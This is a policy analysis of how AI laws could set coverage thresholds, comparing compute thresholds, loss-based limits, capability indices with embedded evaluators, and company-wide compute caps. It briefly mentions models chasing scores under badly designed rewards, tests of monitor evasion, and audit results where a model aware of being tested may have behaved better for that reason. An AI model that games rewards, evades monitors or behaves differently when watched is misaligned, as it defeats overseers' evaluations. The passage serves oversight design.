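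Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish considers that outcome reasonable. This tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and one year if it falls by a factor of ten. Both rates are among the central estimates for recent software progress, so the state would soon have to lower the threshold again.

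Better data alone saves compute more slowly. The comparison of web datasets from 2019 and 2025 suggests a rate of about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, California would need to lower its threshold from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over three years to keep covering the same capability. Adding this rate to an estimate of software progress that already includes better data would count the data gains twice and lower the threshold too fast.

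David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He says it is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models and could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The 100-fold figure looks too high. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶, which is less than ten times the threshold.

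Sacks's worry about startups is more plausible in the long run. Anthropic's draft federal bill treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same run will cost $1.4 million in about six years.

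A revenue condition would exempt most startups, at least from the heavier duties. SB 53 already has one, and Anthropic's proposal is also aimed at large developers. The number of companies affected would then be much smaller than the number of models, partly because each large developer releases several models a year.

The immediate effect of lowering a threshold also shrinks over time, relative to the number of models already covered. In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning made their forecast, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would have covered about 15 times as many models. Their central estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶, so the same change would only about double the number covered.

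Repeatedly cutting a threshold would eventually bring in more models than a regulator could examine closely. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold a year reaches 10²³ in a little over six years. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, and there will be many more by the time the threshold falls that far. A regulator that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability may have to accept covering that many.

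Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run. If the law covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast is a manageable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But better data can make this rule cover the wrong models. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A developer with excellent data could train one of the world's best models with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and avoid the law, even though it covered a worse model trained inefficiently with more compute. One enormous, inefficient run would also raise the threshold for everyone else.

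### Limits based on loss

In OpenAI's post publishing its loss records, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Such a limit still applies when a developer saves compute, because a model that reaches a loss of 0.70 with a third of the expected compute has still reached 0.70. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally, made a similar point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so loss is a better guide than compute alone.

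The choice of training text can still distort the measure. Adding code lowers the loss on a test of code, even if the model is no better at anything else. Some strict filters raised benchmark scores but also raised the loss on reference text. A developer near a limit might therefore choose text that makes its model more useful without lowering the measured loss.

Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing development but objects to basing the limit on loss. 机器之心 describes three objections. Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no drawback, such as by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by using a different training objective. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so reporting a higher one does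 a company little harm.

Kaplan's remaining objection, about safety, is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

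OpenAI acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing developers that use different data. It also notes that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Near that minimum, a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in ability, so limits spaced evenly by loss would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

### Capability scores and embedded evaluators

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements made after all training is complete. These include a broad capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a record of how much AI speeds up the developer's own research. Outside evaluators would work inside the company and test unreleased models. The company would wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, to give the evaluators time to test it.

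A capability index is a more direct measure than compute or loss of what the law is meant to regulate. It includes gains from data, algorithms and reinforcement learning, however little compute they took. It is also harder to manipulate than loss, because a company that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

Data selection can still move the scores by a point or two, as the filters aimed at particular benchmarks did. A company could lower its score by avoiding text that resembles the index's tests. A shift of this size matters close to a limit but would not hide a large gain in ability. Embedded evaluators could add private tests that the developer had not seen when it chose the data.

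The main weakness of an index score is that it can't be measured until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may already be using the model. Compute and loss are known earlier, which is a reason to keep at least one of them as a trigger for testing.

### Limits on the developer instead of the model

A law could also set its threshold by company size, such as revenue above $500 million. Better training data does not change which companies meet that test. But revenue is a poor guide to risk, because the test could miss a company that has little revenue but trains a very capable model with investors' money, and could cover a large company that sells only weak models.

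Total research compute is closer to what regulators care about. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limits on all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable. The definition errs toward including harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up progress, but it excludes categories such as narrow safety research. California's governor has recommended giving the state a related power to cap the compute a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. Wiblin reports that none of these recommendations is law yet and that the legislature returns on 7 December.

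A limit on a company's total compute includes compute that a threshold for single runs excludes, such as that used to develop a new data filter through experiments or to generate synthetic text. The company also could not avoid the limit by splitting its work into many small runs.

Better data would still weaken a fixed cap. If it cuts the compute each model needs to a third, the company can train three times as many models, or better ones, under the same cap. Regulators would have to lower the cap to keep the pace of progress steady, so they would need to know how fast efficiency is improving. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish some of the relevant figures, including how it divides its compute and the share of its research that AI performs. It plans to let embedded evaluators verify them.
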